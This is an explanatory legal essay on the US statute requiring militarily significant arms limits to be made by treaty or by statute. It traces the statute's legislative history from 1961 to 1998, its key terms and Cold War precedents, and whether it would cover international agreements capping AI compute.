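# The US law requiring arms control obligations to be made by treaty or statute, and whether it covers AI agreements

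## What does the law say, and in what ways can the United States bind itself to other countries?

Under section 2573(b) of title 22 of the United States Code, a president generally cannot act alone to commit the United States to limit its own weapons or armed forces. Either two thirds of the senators present must consent to a treaty, or Congress must pass a law that authorises the limit. Congress enacted the first version of this rule in 1961, as part of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, and rewrote it in 1994. The rule may also cover international agreements to restrain artificial intelligence (AI), depending on whether they count as limits on arms.

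### The prohibition and its two exceptions

The rule is in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, in a section headed "Policy formulation". It prohibits action "pursuant to this chapter or any other Act" if the result would "obligate" the country to cut or cap its own "Armed Forces or armaments" "in a militarily significant manner". The "chapter" is the Arms Control and Disarmament Act. The same section also requires the Secretary of State to prepare advice on arms control and prevents the Act from being used to restrict private gun ownership.

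Several of these words narrow the ban. The action has to create an obligation, which a speech or an opening offer in negotiations does not do. The forces or weapons have to be American, so the ban does not cover a deal in which only the other side disarms. The limit also has to matter militarily, a threshold that Congress added in 1994 and never defined. Congress did not define "armaments" either, though the same title of the U.S. Code uses the word in defining "arms control" and "disarmament" as anything from the inspection to the elimination "of armed forces and armaments of all kinds under international agreement".

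Congress allowed two exceptions to the prohibition, either of which is sufficient. The first is the president's treaty-making power under Article II, Section 2, Clause 2 of the Constitution, which requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present. The second is "the enactment of further affirmative legislation", meaning a later act in which Congress authorises the limit. The word "affirmative" suggests that silence from Congress would not be enough.

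The reference to a specific clause of the Constitution matters because "treaty" has more than one meaning. In international law it covers any binding agreement between states. In American usage it normally means only an agreement to which the Senate has consented, though not always. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a report for the Congressional Research Service (the nonpartisan research staff of Congress), cites *Weinberger v. Rossi* (1982), in which the Supreme Court read "treaty" in an employment statute to include agreements that had never gone to the Senate. Section 2573(b) would be hard to read that way, because Congress named the clause that gives the Senate its vote.

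### The Act and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

The ban was a small part of the 1961 Act. The Act's main purpose was to create the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Congress called "a new agency of peace". According to Koplow, in *Arms Control and Disarmament Act (1961) and Amendments*, the Agency had four tasks: to carry out and coordinate research on arms control, prepare and manage American participation in negotiations, inform the public, and prepare for or run systems to check whether countries were keeping their agreements. It usually had only 200 to 300 staff. Its director advised both the Secretary of State and the president, an arrangement meant to ensure that arms control was represented independently in the most senior debates on national security.

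The Agency took the lead on several treaties, including the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere and the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Act that set up the Agency to seek arms agreements also denied the executive branch the power to conclude the important ones by itself. Koplow reads this limit as an attempt to prevent presidents from making arms accords without a vote in Congress.

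Congress later abolished the Agency, and the State Department absorbed its core functions and staff on April 1, 1999. The reorganisation amended the section containing the ban to make the Secretary of State, instead of the Agency's director, responsible for preparing policy advice, but it left the ban itself unchanged.

### Four forms of commitment

Suppose a president wants to promise a rival power that the United States will scrap half of its long-range bombers. The president could make the promise in any of four forms, and the ban applies to them differently.

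| Form | Who must approve it, besides the president | Legally binding between countries? | A militarily significant arms limit in this form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two thirds of the senators present | Yes | Permitted |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Both houses of Congress, by an ordinary act or joint resolution | Yes | Permitted |
| Sole executive agreement | Nobody | Yes | Forbidden on the plain purpose of the ban, though a president could argue that constitutional powers lie outside it |
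| Nonbinding commitment | Nobody | No | Left open, because the ban concerns action that would "obligate" the country |

For an **Article II treaty**, the executive branch negotiates and signs the text, and the president sends it to the Senate. The Foreign Relations Committee usually holds a hearing and writes a report before the full Senate votes. Senators can attach conditions, some of which change what the United States has agreed to. The president, not the Senate, ratifies treaties, and a president who dislikes the Senate's conditions can decline to do so.

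The two-thirds requirement gives a minority of senators a veto. The Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), a study for the Senate, reports that the Treaty of Versailles failed in 1920 with 49 senators in favour and 35 against. Such defeats are rare, though the Senate did vote down a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1999. More often, a treaty without enough support stays pending without a vote. President Carter signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear arms with the Soviet Union in 1979, then asked the Senate to postpone considering it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Senate never voted on it.

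Presidents therefore have good reason to use other forms, and they usually do. Treaties make up less than 7 percent of the country's international agreements since the Second World War era, according to scholarship cited in the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023). But in 2001 the Service found that arms control was the one category of political and military agreements that presidents had concluded mainly as treaties. It suggested that the 1961 Act was part of the reason, because the Act had made plain that Congress wanted to pass judgement on such agreements.

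A **congressional-executive agreement** is based on an ordinary law. Congress can authorise the president to make an agreement before negotiations start, or approve one the president has already signed. It can also do both, by allowing the president to negotiate and sign while keeping a final vote for itself, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) explains. The practice goes back to a 1792 law on exchanging mail with foreign post offices. The North American Free Trade Agreement took this form, as did an important arms agreement, the SALT I Interim Agreement, which was a five-year stopgap on Soviet and American offensive nuclear weapons. President Nixon submitted it to both houses in 1972, and Congress approved it by law.

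For the bomber deal, this route would involve the House of Representatives and remove the need for a two-thirds vote in the Senate. There is an old dispute over whether the Constitution allows this route for every subject, and no court has settled it. Mulligan cites the legal scholar John Yoo, who argued in 2001 that arms control is among the matters that require a treaty, and other scholars who regard the two forms as interchangeable. *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States’ Obligations* (1996), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose opinions state the executive branch's view of the law, concluded that Congress may authorise an executive agreement that substantially changes American obligations, even under an existing arms control treaty. In consenting to several arms treaties, the Senate has declared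 that it will consider militarily significant limits only as treaties, although section 2573(b) allows either form.

A president can also make an executive agreement under the authority of an earlier treaty. Arms control treaties often set up joint bodies that work out technical changes this way, without another Senate vote. Such an agreement seems to fit the ban's treaty exception if the earlier treaty authorises it, though that can be disputed.

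In a **sole executive agreement**, the president relies on the Constitution alone for authority. Presidents have cited their general executive power, their command of the armed forces and their authority to receive ambassadors. The 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War was one. Presidents still use the form regularly. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists a security agreement with Ukraine, an agreement on the status of American forces in Ecuador and one with Italy on classified information, all of which the State Department justified solely by the president's powers under Article II. The extent of those powers is less certain. The Supreme Court has upheld sole executive agreements that settled financial claims against foreign governments, but the courts have said little about other subjects.

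Under international law, a bomber deal in this form would bind the United States to the rival power just as a treaty would. The domestic rule matters because, without it, one person's signature could commit the country to disarm. Congress seems to have meant to stop exactly this kind of deal. But the ban applies to action taken "pursuant to this chapter or any other Act", so a president might claim to be acting under the Constitution alone and therefore outside the ban. Whether that argument works depends on how the Constitution divides power over the armed forces between the president and Congress.

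A **nonbinding commitment** is a promise that governments do not intend to be legally enforceable, though it can still carry considerable political weight. In the 1975 Helsinki Accords, 35 countries made nonbinding commitments on borders, human rights and military confidence-building. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush signed a nonbinding agreement among NATO and former Warsaw Pact countries that the White House said set "politically binding limits on military manpower in Europe".

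The executive branch maintains that it can make nonbinding promises without approval from Congress, which has long disputed how far that authority goes. State Department regulations presume that an agreement is legally binding unless it contains an express provision to the contrary or there is clear evidence that the parties intended otherwise. A 2022 change in the law requires the Secretary of State to send Congress the texts of nonbinding instruments that could significantly affect foreign policy. But the Congressional Research Service notes an exemption for those made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. A nonbinding military understanding could therefore be made without a vote in Congress or a report to it.

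If the president merely announced an intention to scrap the bombers, and the rival power announced something similar, the United States would have no legal obligation to scrap them. The law's wording alone therefore suggests that the ban would not apply. This is somewhat odd, since a nonbinding promise that both sides keep can remove as many bombers as a treaty.

For most subjects, the State Department has considerable freedom to choose among the binding forms. Its internal procedure lists eight factors, which officials can weigh differently, including the risks to the nation as a whole, past American practice with similar agreements and the preference of Congress. Section 2573(b) is stricter. If a binding agreement counts as a militarily significant limit on American arms, the president needs the approval of the Senate or Congress.

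### Why an AI agreement raises the question

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models, measured in chips or in arithmetic operations. A training run is the process of building a model by using large amounts of compute to adjust it on large amounts of data. Because the most capable models need so much compute, it is an obvious thing for an international agreement to limit. Governments might agree, for example, to ban training runs above a certain size or to cap the number of advanced chips in each country.

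A data centre full of chips is harder to classify as an armament than a bomber is. A private company may own it and use it to serve ordinary customers, but the models trained there may also write software for the armed forces, help to find targets or attack an enemy's networks. A cap on training runs could leave every existing weapon in place and still restrict what the military could build or buy a few years later. An agreement about AI in weapons, such as a limit on drones that select their own targets, would be much closer to what Congress had in mind in 1961.

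No known court decision or OLC opinion has applied section 2573(b) to any of these cases. If a binding cap on compute is a militarily significant arms limit, a president would need the approval of two thirds of the Senate or a majority in both houses. If it is closer to an industry regulation, section 2573(b) does not apply, and the president's authority to sign it alone would depend on other statutes and the Constitution.

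## Why did Congress write the rule, and how has its wording changed?

Congress passed the ban in 1961 with nuclear weapons and large armies in mind. It was creating an agency to work towards what the Act called "ultimate world disarmament", and many members and voters distrusted that goal. Congress used the ban to assure them that the United States would not give up weapons without a vote. The wording stayed the same until 1994, when Congress rewrote it and limited the ban to "militarily significant" reductions.

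### Disarmament plans in 1961

In September 1961 the United States presented the United Nations General Assembly with a programme for general and complete disarmament, which the State Department published as *Freedom From War* (1961). Countries would gradually reduce their ability to make war while international institutions for settling disputes and keeping the peace grew stronger. Eventually countries would disband their national armed forces, except those needed to keep order at home and contribute to a UN Peace Force. The Federation of American Scientists reported in its newsletter that, by the end of the plan's third stage, the Peace Force would be stronger than any state's remaining internal forces.

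Congress was debating the new agency in the same month. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee published *United States Disarmament Agency for World Peace and Security* (1961), a report on the Senate bill, on September 6. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published *To establish United States Arms Control Agency* (1961) six days later. The two titles suggest a difference in emphasis, and the agency's final name, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, combined terms from both.

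Supporters mostly made a practical case. Senator Edmund Muskie (1961), in *Creation of U.S. Agency for Arms Control and Disarmament*, blamed the lack of progress in arms talks mainly on the Soviet Union's refusal to accept effective controls. But he also said American negotiators had often been disorganised and poorly prepared.

Opposition was strong in the Senate. On September 8 Senator Barry Goldwater proposed to remove the agency's authority to conduct, support or coordinate studies on disarmament. The amendment, which would have taken away much of the agency's purpose, failed by 43 votes to 46, according to Voteview's *87th Congress > Senate > Vote 177* (1961). The House passed its bill more easily, by 290 to 54. Negotiators from the two chambers then agreed on a final text in the rush before Congress adjourned, and the Act became law on September 26.

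Congress wrote the ban as a proviso, a qualification beginning "Provided, however", in section 33, which required the Agency's director to prepare recommendations on arms control policy. This was an odd place for a rule about committing the country to disarm, since recommendations aren't binding. But the proviso covered action "under this or any other law", so it applied beyond the director's recommendations and even beyond the Act.

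Other parts of the Act give some idea of what Congress meant by arms. The *Arms Control and Disarmament Act* (1961) authorised research on limiting "armed forces and armaments", and named thermonuclear, nuclear, missile, conventional, bacteriological, chemical and radiological weapons. The word "including" before the list left room for other weapons. The Act also let the director plan systems of inspection and control, but he could put them into effect only "as authorized by law", so Congress kept that decision for itself, as it did in the proviso.

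The Act gives no reason for the proviso. In 1972 the Justice Department's OLC wrote that its purpose was to "prevent the President from acting on his own in making arms limitation agreements", and cited the congressional debate of 1961. This reading helped the OLC defend President Nixon's standstill agreement with the Soviet Union, under which both countries would hold back from certain acts while the SALT I accords awaited approval. The OLC argued that Nixon was not acting on his own, because he was working closely with Congress and asking for its approval. Still, the president's own lawyers accepted that Congress had aimed the rule at presidents as well as at the new agency.

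### The Senate's attempt to loosen the ban in 1963

Members of Congress discussed the proviso at length in 1963, after the Agency asked for more money and simpler security checks on its contractors. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1963) used the Agency's bill to propose two amendments to section 33. One concerned private firearms, and the other would have removed the words "or any other law" so that the proviso applied only to action taken under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act.

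The committee explained that the Act should not "by inadvertence venture into constitutional questions" outside its subject. It called the proviso "an essential safeguard" and insisted that its substance would not change. This last claim is hard to accept, because the amended proviso would not have applied if a president had found authority for an arms limit in some other statute, such as a law on defence or atomic energy. The committee's concern shows that senators thought the existing words were broad enough to raise constitutional questions, presumably about the president's own powers.

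The bill the Senate passed dropped the reference to further affirmative legislation and required only that arms reductions follow "the constitutional processes of the United States". This would have been much easier for a president to satisfy, because presidents regularly make executive agreements on their own authority and regard doing so as a constitutional process. A president could therefore have claimed to comply without asking Congress.

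The House Foreign Affairs Committee struck out the Senate's wording and kept the 1961 text. Its chairman, Thomas Morgan of Pennsylvania, explained the decision to the House on November 20, in a debate printed in the Congressional Record (1963). Morgan said that an obligation to disarm or to limit American forces needed either a treaty approved by the Senate or a majority vote in both houses. Frances Bolton of Ohio, who managed the debate for the Republicans, agreed, telling members that nothing could happen without a treaty or "the aggressive action" of the House and the Senate.

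The House prevailed, and the bill that became law on November 26 left the proviso exactly as Congress had written it in 1961. Courts tend to be wary of what a later Congress says about an earlier one's intentions, so the 1963 speeches are limited evidence of what members thought in 1961. But Congress's decision in 1963 to keep the stricter text over a looser one is better evidence that it wanted a vote on arms limits.

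The Agency's defenders relied heavily on the proviso during the debate. Morgan said that some Americans apparently regarded the Agency as "directing a conspiracy against the security of the United States". He assured the House that the Agency could not take control of the armed forces or hand them over to the United Nations, and that neither it nor the president could obligate the country to disarm without congressional approval. Bolton made the same point and added that the Agency did not think complete disarmament was attainable in the world as it was.

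Several members were unconvinced. William Bray of Indiana, who had voted for the Agency in 1961, quoted a study prepared for the Agency which argued that the West benefited from the Soviet police's ability to keep order. He called this a defence of "Communist slavery". Robert Sikes of Florida read out the passage in *Freedom From War* about disbanding national armies. He thought whatever success the United States had in dealing with the Soviet Union came from its military strength, and that it would be better to let the Agency die.

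### What the proviso could not prevent

Two Republicans from Washington State, William Stinson and Thomas Pelly, questioned how much protection the proviso gave. Stinson asked how the president had been able to agree at the United Nations not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. Morgan replied that there had been no agreement. He said the United States had stated its own policy and the General Assembly had passed a resolution approving it, which "does not constitute an agreement or a commitment". Stinson asked whether Congress had been consulted. Morgan said it had not, and that a president did not need its approval "to make a statement of policy".

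This was a significant concession from the proviso's main defender in the House. Keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit is a real military restraint, but Morgan thought the president could announce it alone because the announcement created no obligation. Pelly was less sure about the law and feared that a UN resolution could bind the country. Morgan's view fits the proviso's wording better, because the proviso applied only to action that would "obligate" the United States, but neither view settles how a court would read it.

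Pelly's larger worry was that presidents would ignore the proviso. His precedent was the 1958 law that created NASA, which provided for the Senate's advice and consent to agreements on international cooperation in space. When President Eisenhower signed it, he said he did not read this provision as ruling out "less formal arrangements". The State Department had since decided that none of NASA's agreements with other countries needed to go to the Senate. Pelly expected the department to treat section 33 the same way.

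The comparison is imperfect because Section 33 expressly prohibited action ("no action shall be taken"), which makes it harder to read as merely one option among several. But Pelly was right that the proviso depended heavily on the executive branch's willingness to follow it. He trusted Congress's control of spending more. When President Kennedy suggested a joint moon landing with the Soviet Union, Pelly had proposed an amendment to stop the government from spending space funds on it without congressional approval. Even so, he preferred the 1961 wording of the proviso to the Senate's, which he thought would make arms agreements even less likely to reach Congress.

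### The worry about private firearms

The 1963 law made one addition to section 33. It stated that nothing in the Act authorised any government agency to interfere with an individual's acquisition, possession or use of firearms for the lawful purposes of personal defence, sport, recreation, education or training.

Sikes had sponsored this sentence in the House, and Senator Bourke Hickenlooper of Iowa had sponsored an identical one in the Senate. Sikes thought the Act's language was "idealistic and broad". He feared that if the Agency achieved little abroad, it might turn to regulating guns at home to justify its existence. Agency officials had given assurances that it would not, but Sikes pointed out that they could not speak for their successors. He said the National Rifle Association and magazines such as *Guns & Ammo* and *Outdoor Life* wanted the law to be explicit.

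The Act offered little support for this fear. Its definition of disarmament covered "armaments of all kinds", but only "under international agreement". The Senate Foreign Relations Committee said that nothing in the original Act would have let the Agency deal with private guns. It recommended the sentence anyway, because "sportsmen and others" were concerned.

The sentence about private firearms is weak evidence that Congress gave "armaments" an unusually wide meaning. Excluding these firearms might suggest that the word would otherwise cover them, but the committee regarded the sentence as a reassurance. The sentence only prevents officials from using this Act as authority to restrict guns, and does not affect restrictions under other laws.

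### The 1994 rewrite

On April 30, 1994, Congress replaced the whole section in a law authorising the State Department's activities. It separated the ban from the provision on policy advice and reworded most of the ban.

| Element | Section 33, 1961 to 1994 | Section 2573(b), since 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the section | A proviso to the sentence on the director's recommendations | A separate subsection, headed "Prohibition" |
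| Authority for the action | "under this or any other law" | "pursuant to this chapter or any other Act" |
| Effect on American arms | "to disarm or to reduce or to limit" | "to reduce or limit" |
| Size of the effect | No threshold | "in a militarily significant manner" |
| Treaty exception | "the treaty making power of the President under the Constitution" | The treaty-making power in "Article II, Section 2, Clause 2" |
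| Legislative exception | "authorized by further affirmative legislation" | "authorized by the enactment of further affirmative legislation" |

The notes to the U.S. Code's *Policy formulation* section record these changes but not the reasons for them, though the wording suggests why Congress made some of them.

**The new threshold** made the largest difference. Read literally, the 1961 text required approval from the Senate or Congress even for a binding promise to scrap one obsolete aircraft. Since 1994, such a promise has needed approval only if the aircraft matters militarily. A threshold is useful because arms control involves many small adjustments, such as changes to inspection procedures or to the way a treaty counts weapons, and few of them deserve a vote in Congress. But Congress did not define the threshold, so the executive branch can argue that a particular limit is too small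 to count.

The phrase resembles wording in declarations the Senate has attached to its approval of arms treaties, so the drafters may have borrowed it. If they did, they adopted the Senate's threshold but did not insist, as the Senate had, that agreements meeting it be made as treaties.

Dropping "disarm" probably changed little. A country that disarms also reduces its armaments, so the remaining words still cover disarmament. The old word reflected official American policy in 1961, which was complete disarmament.

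**Replacing "law" with "Act"** could matter more. An Act is a statute passed by Congress, while "law" can also include treaties and the Constitution. The change addresses some of the Senate committee's 1963 concern, but the committee had proposed limiting the ban to action under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, and the new wording still covers action under other statutes. It is less clear whether the ban applies to a president who relies on the Constitution alone.

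**Citing the Constitution's treaty clause by number** removed an ambiguity. The 1961 text referred only to the president's "treaty making power", which a president might have claimed included some executive agreements. The Supreme Court's broad reading of "treaty" in *Weinberger v. Rossi* had made that claim more plausible, but the citation makes it hard to sustain. Morgan had already understood the exception in this narrower way in 1963, so the new wording seems to have confirmed an existing view.

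**Adding "the enactment of"** stressed that a bill must become law before it can authorise an arms limit, so a favourable committee report, a resolution passed by one chamber or a pending bill is not enough. The old reference to "legislation" already suggested this, but the new phrase makes it harder to repeat the OLC's 1972 argument, which defended the standstill partly because the president had asked Congress for approval.

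Putting the ban in its own subsection may also matter legally. Before 1994, the ban was a proviso attached to the director's duties, so a lawyer could argue that it should be read in light of those duties. That argument was never strong, given the reference to "any other law", and the present layout makes it weaker still. In the same rewrite, Congress widened the policy advice provision to include nonproliferation, meaning efforts to stop weapons from spreading to more countries.

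### The 1998 changes

The 1994 rewrite left out the sentence on private firearms. Congress restored that protection in October 1998 as subsection (c), headed "Statutory construction". Like the 1963 sentence, it governs how to interpret the Act and does not alter the ban in subsection (b).

Congress made this change in the same large spending law that abolished the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. A different part of that law renumbered section 33 of the Act as section 303.

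The ban therefore outlasted the agency that had made it politically necessary, which fits the view that Congress wanted to restrain presidents as well as the Agency's director. But this is modest evidence, because the 1998 law reorganised much of the foreign policy bureaucracy, and members may have left the ban in place without giving it much thought.

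## What kinds of commitment do the words of the ban cover?

Section 2573(b) applies only to agreements that obligate the United States to reduce or limit its own armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. Each of these terms can be read narrowly, which leaves presidents more freedom, or broadly, which requires them to seek approval more often.

### Promises with and without legal force

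On the narrow reading of "obligate", the ban covers only promises that create a duty under international law. Bunn and Rhinelander (1997), in *The Duma-Senate Logjam on Arms Control*, applied this reading to the nuclear cuts that President George H. W. Bush announced in 1991, which were among the largest of the period. The United States would withdraw most of its shorter-range nuclear weapons from Europe and all of them from its surface ships, and would dismantle more than 3,000 warheads. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps. The two governments signed no agreement, and Bush did not ask Congress to approve the cuts. Bunn and Rhinelander concluded that he had not violated the Act, because his announcement did not "obligate" the United States to disarm.

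George Bunn's opinion carries some weight because he had been the first general counsel of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He and Rhinelander also noted that a government can abandon an announcement more easily than a treaty. This supports the narrow reading, because if Congress feared that one president would bind the country, it had less to fear from a policy that the next president could reverse.

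The broad reading covers any serious promise to another government, and it is closer to everyday English. President Reagan, for example, insisted that the 1986 Stockholm Accord on military exercises in Europe should be a "political obligation". The broad reading also has some support in the Act. In a provision of the U.S. Code on annual reports, Congress asked whether other countries were keeping the "obligations undertaken" in their "agreements or commitments", and gave the Missile Technology Control Regime as an example. The regime is an informal set of common guidelines on missile exports, with no legal force. Congress first enacted the reporting requirement in the same 1994 law that rewrote the ban, but has since amended the requirement.

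The narrow reading still seems better. Congress wanted a wide range of information about other countries' conduct, and using "obligations" loosely in a request for a report did no harm. But in the ban, whether a president needs approval depends on what the word means. The two exceptions also fit the narrow reading, because treaties and legislation are the usual ways to give a promise legal force.

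However, Thomas Morgan's 1963 contrast between a statement of policy and "an agreement or a commitment" leaves some doubt, because a signed political pact is arguably a commitment even if it has no legal force. Bunn and Rhinelander also warned that a court might find a "political commitment" legally binding, whatever the parties had called it. A president who wants to stay outside the ban therefore cannot rely on the document's title alone.

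### Hotlines, warnings and inspections

The ban covers only action to "reduce or limit" armed forces and armaments, while the U.S. Code's definition of arms control also includes "identification, verification, inspection" and "control". Congress wrote the definition and the original ban in the same Act, so the difference is probably deliberate. If Congress had wanted a vote on every arms control agreement, it could have used the term "arms control" in the ban.

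On the narrow reading, the ban therefore does not cover agreements to reveal information about US forces or to warn another country about their movements. Presidents made several agreements of roughly this kind with the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

| Agreement | What the United States agreed to do | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 (updated in 1971 and 1984) | Maintain a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow | Yes |
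| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Keep its naval ships and aircraft from harassing Soviet ones | Yes |
| Stockholm Accord, 1986 | Give notice of large military exercises in Europe, accept limits on their size, and admit observers and inspectors | No |
| Missile launch notification, 1988 | Tell the Soviet Union about ballistic missile launches in advance | Yes |

Bunn and Rhinelander cite the three binding agreements as precedents for arms control that no legislature approved. The Department of Justice's 1996 opinion on congressional-executive agreements also lists the 1963 hotline agreement among security agreements that presidents made without the Senate.

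Bunn and Rhinelander's explanation is that a president can make a binding agreement alone if it does not reduce or limit American arms in a militarily significant way. But the ban had no military threshold until 1994, and all three agreements were made before then. So the presidents who made them could not have relied on the limits being small. Unless they thought section 33 did not apply to them, they must have believed that the agreements did not "limit" American forces at all.

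That is easy to accept for the hotline, because a communications link takes nothing away from the armed forces. In 1961 Congress included "improvements in the methods of communications between nations" among the subjects the Agency should study. It evidently regarded such links as part of arms control, but there is no sign that it thought they needed a treaty.

The Incidents at Sea agreement is harder to classify, because it restricts what captains and pilots may do. On a broad reading, rules of conduct "limit" the armed forces, much as a speed limit restricts drivers without reducing the number of cars. On a narrow reading, the ban covers only the size and equipment of the forces, so the 1972 agreement set no limit of that kind. The broad reading would have been awkward before 1994, because the United States makes many agreements about its troops' conduct in other countries, and each might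 have needed approval.

But the narrow reading can also exclude too much. Suppose a president made a binding promise to keep every missile submarine in port. The navy would have as many submarines as before, but it could not use them. Bunn and Rhinelander discuss a milder version, in which both countries take the warheads off some of their missiles and store them. They thought presidents could do this through parallel announcements or a political agreement, and noted that either side could put the warheads back. But if such a promise were legally binding, it would be hard to argue that it did not limit American armaments. A sensible reading of "limit" would include restrictions that take weapons out of use but not ordinary rules of conduct.

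Inspections can be intrusive without limiting anything. According to *START II Treaty* (1995), a Senate Foreign Relations Committee report on a proposed treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, Russian inspectors would have been able to look inside the weapons bays of the B-2 bomber. The United States would have given up some secrecy, though it could have covered the most sensitive parts, and it would have kept the bomber. *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft, 2014) describes other duties that make monitoring easier, such as displaying weapons in the open on request and not encrypting data from missile tests. The encryption rule is closer to a limit because it changes how the military tests missiles, but it does not restrict which missiles the country may have.

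Presidents are still not entirely free to accept inspections, since the Act allows inspection systems to take effect only "as authorized by law". That separate condition is further evidence that Congress did not think the ban already covered inspections. The question seldom arises by itself, because most inspections check compliance with a limit that needs approval anyway. An exception was the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed countries to fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. Ifft notes that it was not meant to monitor any particular agreement. The United States joined it by treaty, but that does not show that the ban required one, since presidents can have other reasons to want the Senate's support.

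A limit can also exist without a reduction. Under side agreements to the 1991 START treaty, each side could deploy no more than 880 nuclear cruise missiles at sea. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's 1995 report includes a projection that the United States would have about 350 warheads for such missiles after START II. A ceiling that high is still a limit in the ordinary sense. These agreements were only politically binding, so on the narrow reading of "obligate" they were outside the ban. If they had been legally binding, the president could have argued after 1994 that a ceiling so far above American plans was not militarily significant.

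### Which forces and weapons count

Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which governs the military, defines the armed forces as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force and Coast Guard. That definition formally applies only to title 10, but it is a natural guide to the same words in the ban. A binding cap on the number of American soldiers would clearly count. A cap on the staff of an intelligence agency probably would not. The agency's armed drones could still be "armaments of the United States", however, because that phrase does not require the armed forces to own the weapons.

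The meaning of "armaments" is less certain. It could mean only weapons or, more broadly, whatever a country needs in order to fight. The types of armament that Congress listed in 1961, from thermonuclear to radiological, were all weapons. In the same list of research subjects, Congress told the Agency to analyse "levels of industrial production" to work out how much countries were spending on armaments. It apparently thought of factory output as evidence about armaments rather than as a kind of armament.

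A later provision, the U.S. Code's *Arms control information*, supports the same reading. It requires government agencies to give the Secretary of State information about programmes for "armaments, ammunition, implements of war, or military facilities" that cost more than $250 million in total or more than $50 million in a year. Courts usually try to read each word in a list as adding something to the others, and Congress would not have needed to name ammunition and military facilities separately if "armaments" already included them.

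This argument has limits. Congress added the provision in 1975, so it is weak evidence of what members meant in 1961, and drafters often include overlapping words to be safe. The argument could also lead to absurd results. A promise to destroy every artillery shell in the country would leave the guns in place but make them useless, and it is hard to believe that Congress would have let a president make that promise alone. A promise to close most military bases might not be covered by the word "armaments" but would still limit the armed forces.

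### The 1978 opinion on civilian technology

The 1975 provision originally required formal statements on how major weapons programmes would affect arms control, as well as the sharing of information. Koplow's *Un-Repeal* describes these arms control impact statements as an imitation of environmental impact statements and a "conspicuous failure". They took officials a great deal of time and hardly ever changed a decision. Congress abolished them in 1994 but kept the duty to share information.

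While the statements existed, two agencies disagreed about which programmes needed one. Besides nuclear and expensive military programmes, the requirement covered any programme involving "weapons systems or technology" that might significantly affect arms control. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought "technology" meant technology of any kind, so it believed it could demand a statement about the breeder reactor, a civilian reactor designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses. The reactor mattered to arms control because that fuel is plutonium, which a country can also use in bombs. The Department of Energy thought the phrase meant weapons systems or weapons technology, which would exclude the reactor.

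The OLC agreed with the Department of Energy in February 1978. It reasoned that the rest of the provision was about weapons programmes, and that writers often put one adjective in front of several nouns to avoid repeating it. It also relied on a 1975 ruling in the House. Representative Paul Simon had proposed an amendment requiring reports on transfers of nuclear material to other countries. After an objection that this would include peaceful transfers, Representative Barbara Jordan, who was presiding, ruled that the amendment did not belong in the bill, saying the provision only required information about "defense systems". The OLC concluded that agencies did not have to write statements for programmes "not designed or intended to be applied as weapons".

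Less than six months later, Congress changed the wording to "technology with potential military application or weapons systems". The new wording made it very difficult to exclude civilian technology with military uses. In the same law, Congress required agencies to provide an unclassified version of any secret impact statement, so it seems to have wanted more information in general.

The episode is relevant because it concerned civilian technology under the same Act, although the OLC was not interpreting the ban and did not define "armaments". It supports a narrow reading of the ban better than a broad one. Congress explicitly named dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses, when it wanted to include it. In 1994 it amended this provision and rewrote the ban in the same law, yet the ban still mentions only armed forces and armaments. Congress could use broad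 wording when it was only asking for information, whereas the same wording in the ban would have required approval for agreements about civilian industry. Someone who favours a broad reading could still say that Congress had rejected the executive branch's attempt to confine the Act to weapons.

The OLC's test depended on what a programme was designed or intended for. If lawyers applied a similar test to "armaments", a missile would count and a power station would not, while a general-purpose technology such as AI could count or not, depending on its use.

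Presidents made two legally binding executive agreements with Russia about material for nuclear weapons. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy up to 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from Russian weapons, and promised not to use it in American ones. In June 1994 it promised not to use its production reactors at Hanford and Savannah River to make plutonium for weapons again, and Russia agreed to convert two of its own. Bunn and Rhinelander thought the reactor agreement did not oblige either country to reduce or limit its arms, although it would prevent those reactors from producing more weapons-grade plutonium.

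The reactor agreement is a useful precedent because it came two months after Congress rewrote the ban. But the United States had already stopped making plutonium at these sites and had thousands of warheads, so it gave up little by promising to make no more. If it had needed new plutonium to maintain its arsenal, the same promise would have limited its armaments almost as effectively as a cap on warheads. The precedent supports treating materials differently from weapons, but perhaps only when the weapons do not depend on new supplies of those materials.

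The words "of the United States" exclude some agreements about weapons. For example, the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime restrict what American companies can sell abroad. They may keep other countries from getting missiles, but they don't limit how many the United States can build. Even if the guidelines were legally binding, they would not limit the armaments "of the United States" on an ordinary reading of that phrase.

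### What makes a limit militarily significant

Officials and experts had used the phrase "militarily significant" for years in debates about cheating on arms treaties before Congress put it into the ban. No inspection system can catch every violation, so governments have to decide how much undetected cheating they could tolerate. In the preface to a 1985 book on verification by Allan Krass, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute asked "what scale of evasion would be militarily significant". It added that disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable. The same is likely to be true of disagreements about the ban, since presidents who want an agreement have a reason to call its limits minor and opponents have the opposite incentive.

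In January 1992, Secretary of State James Baker told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a treaty was verifiable if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation "before it became a threat to national security". This test links "militarily significant" to danger but sets no threshold for how large a violation has to be.

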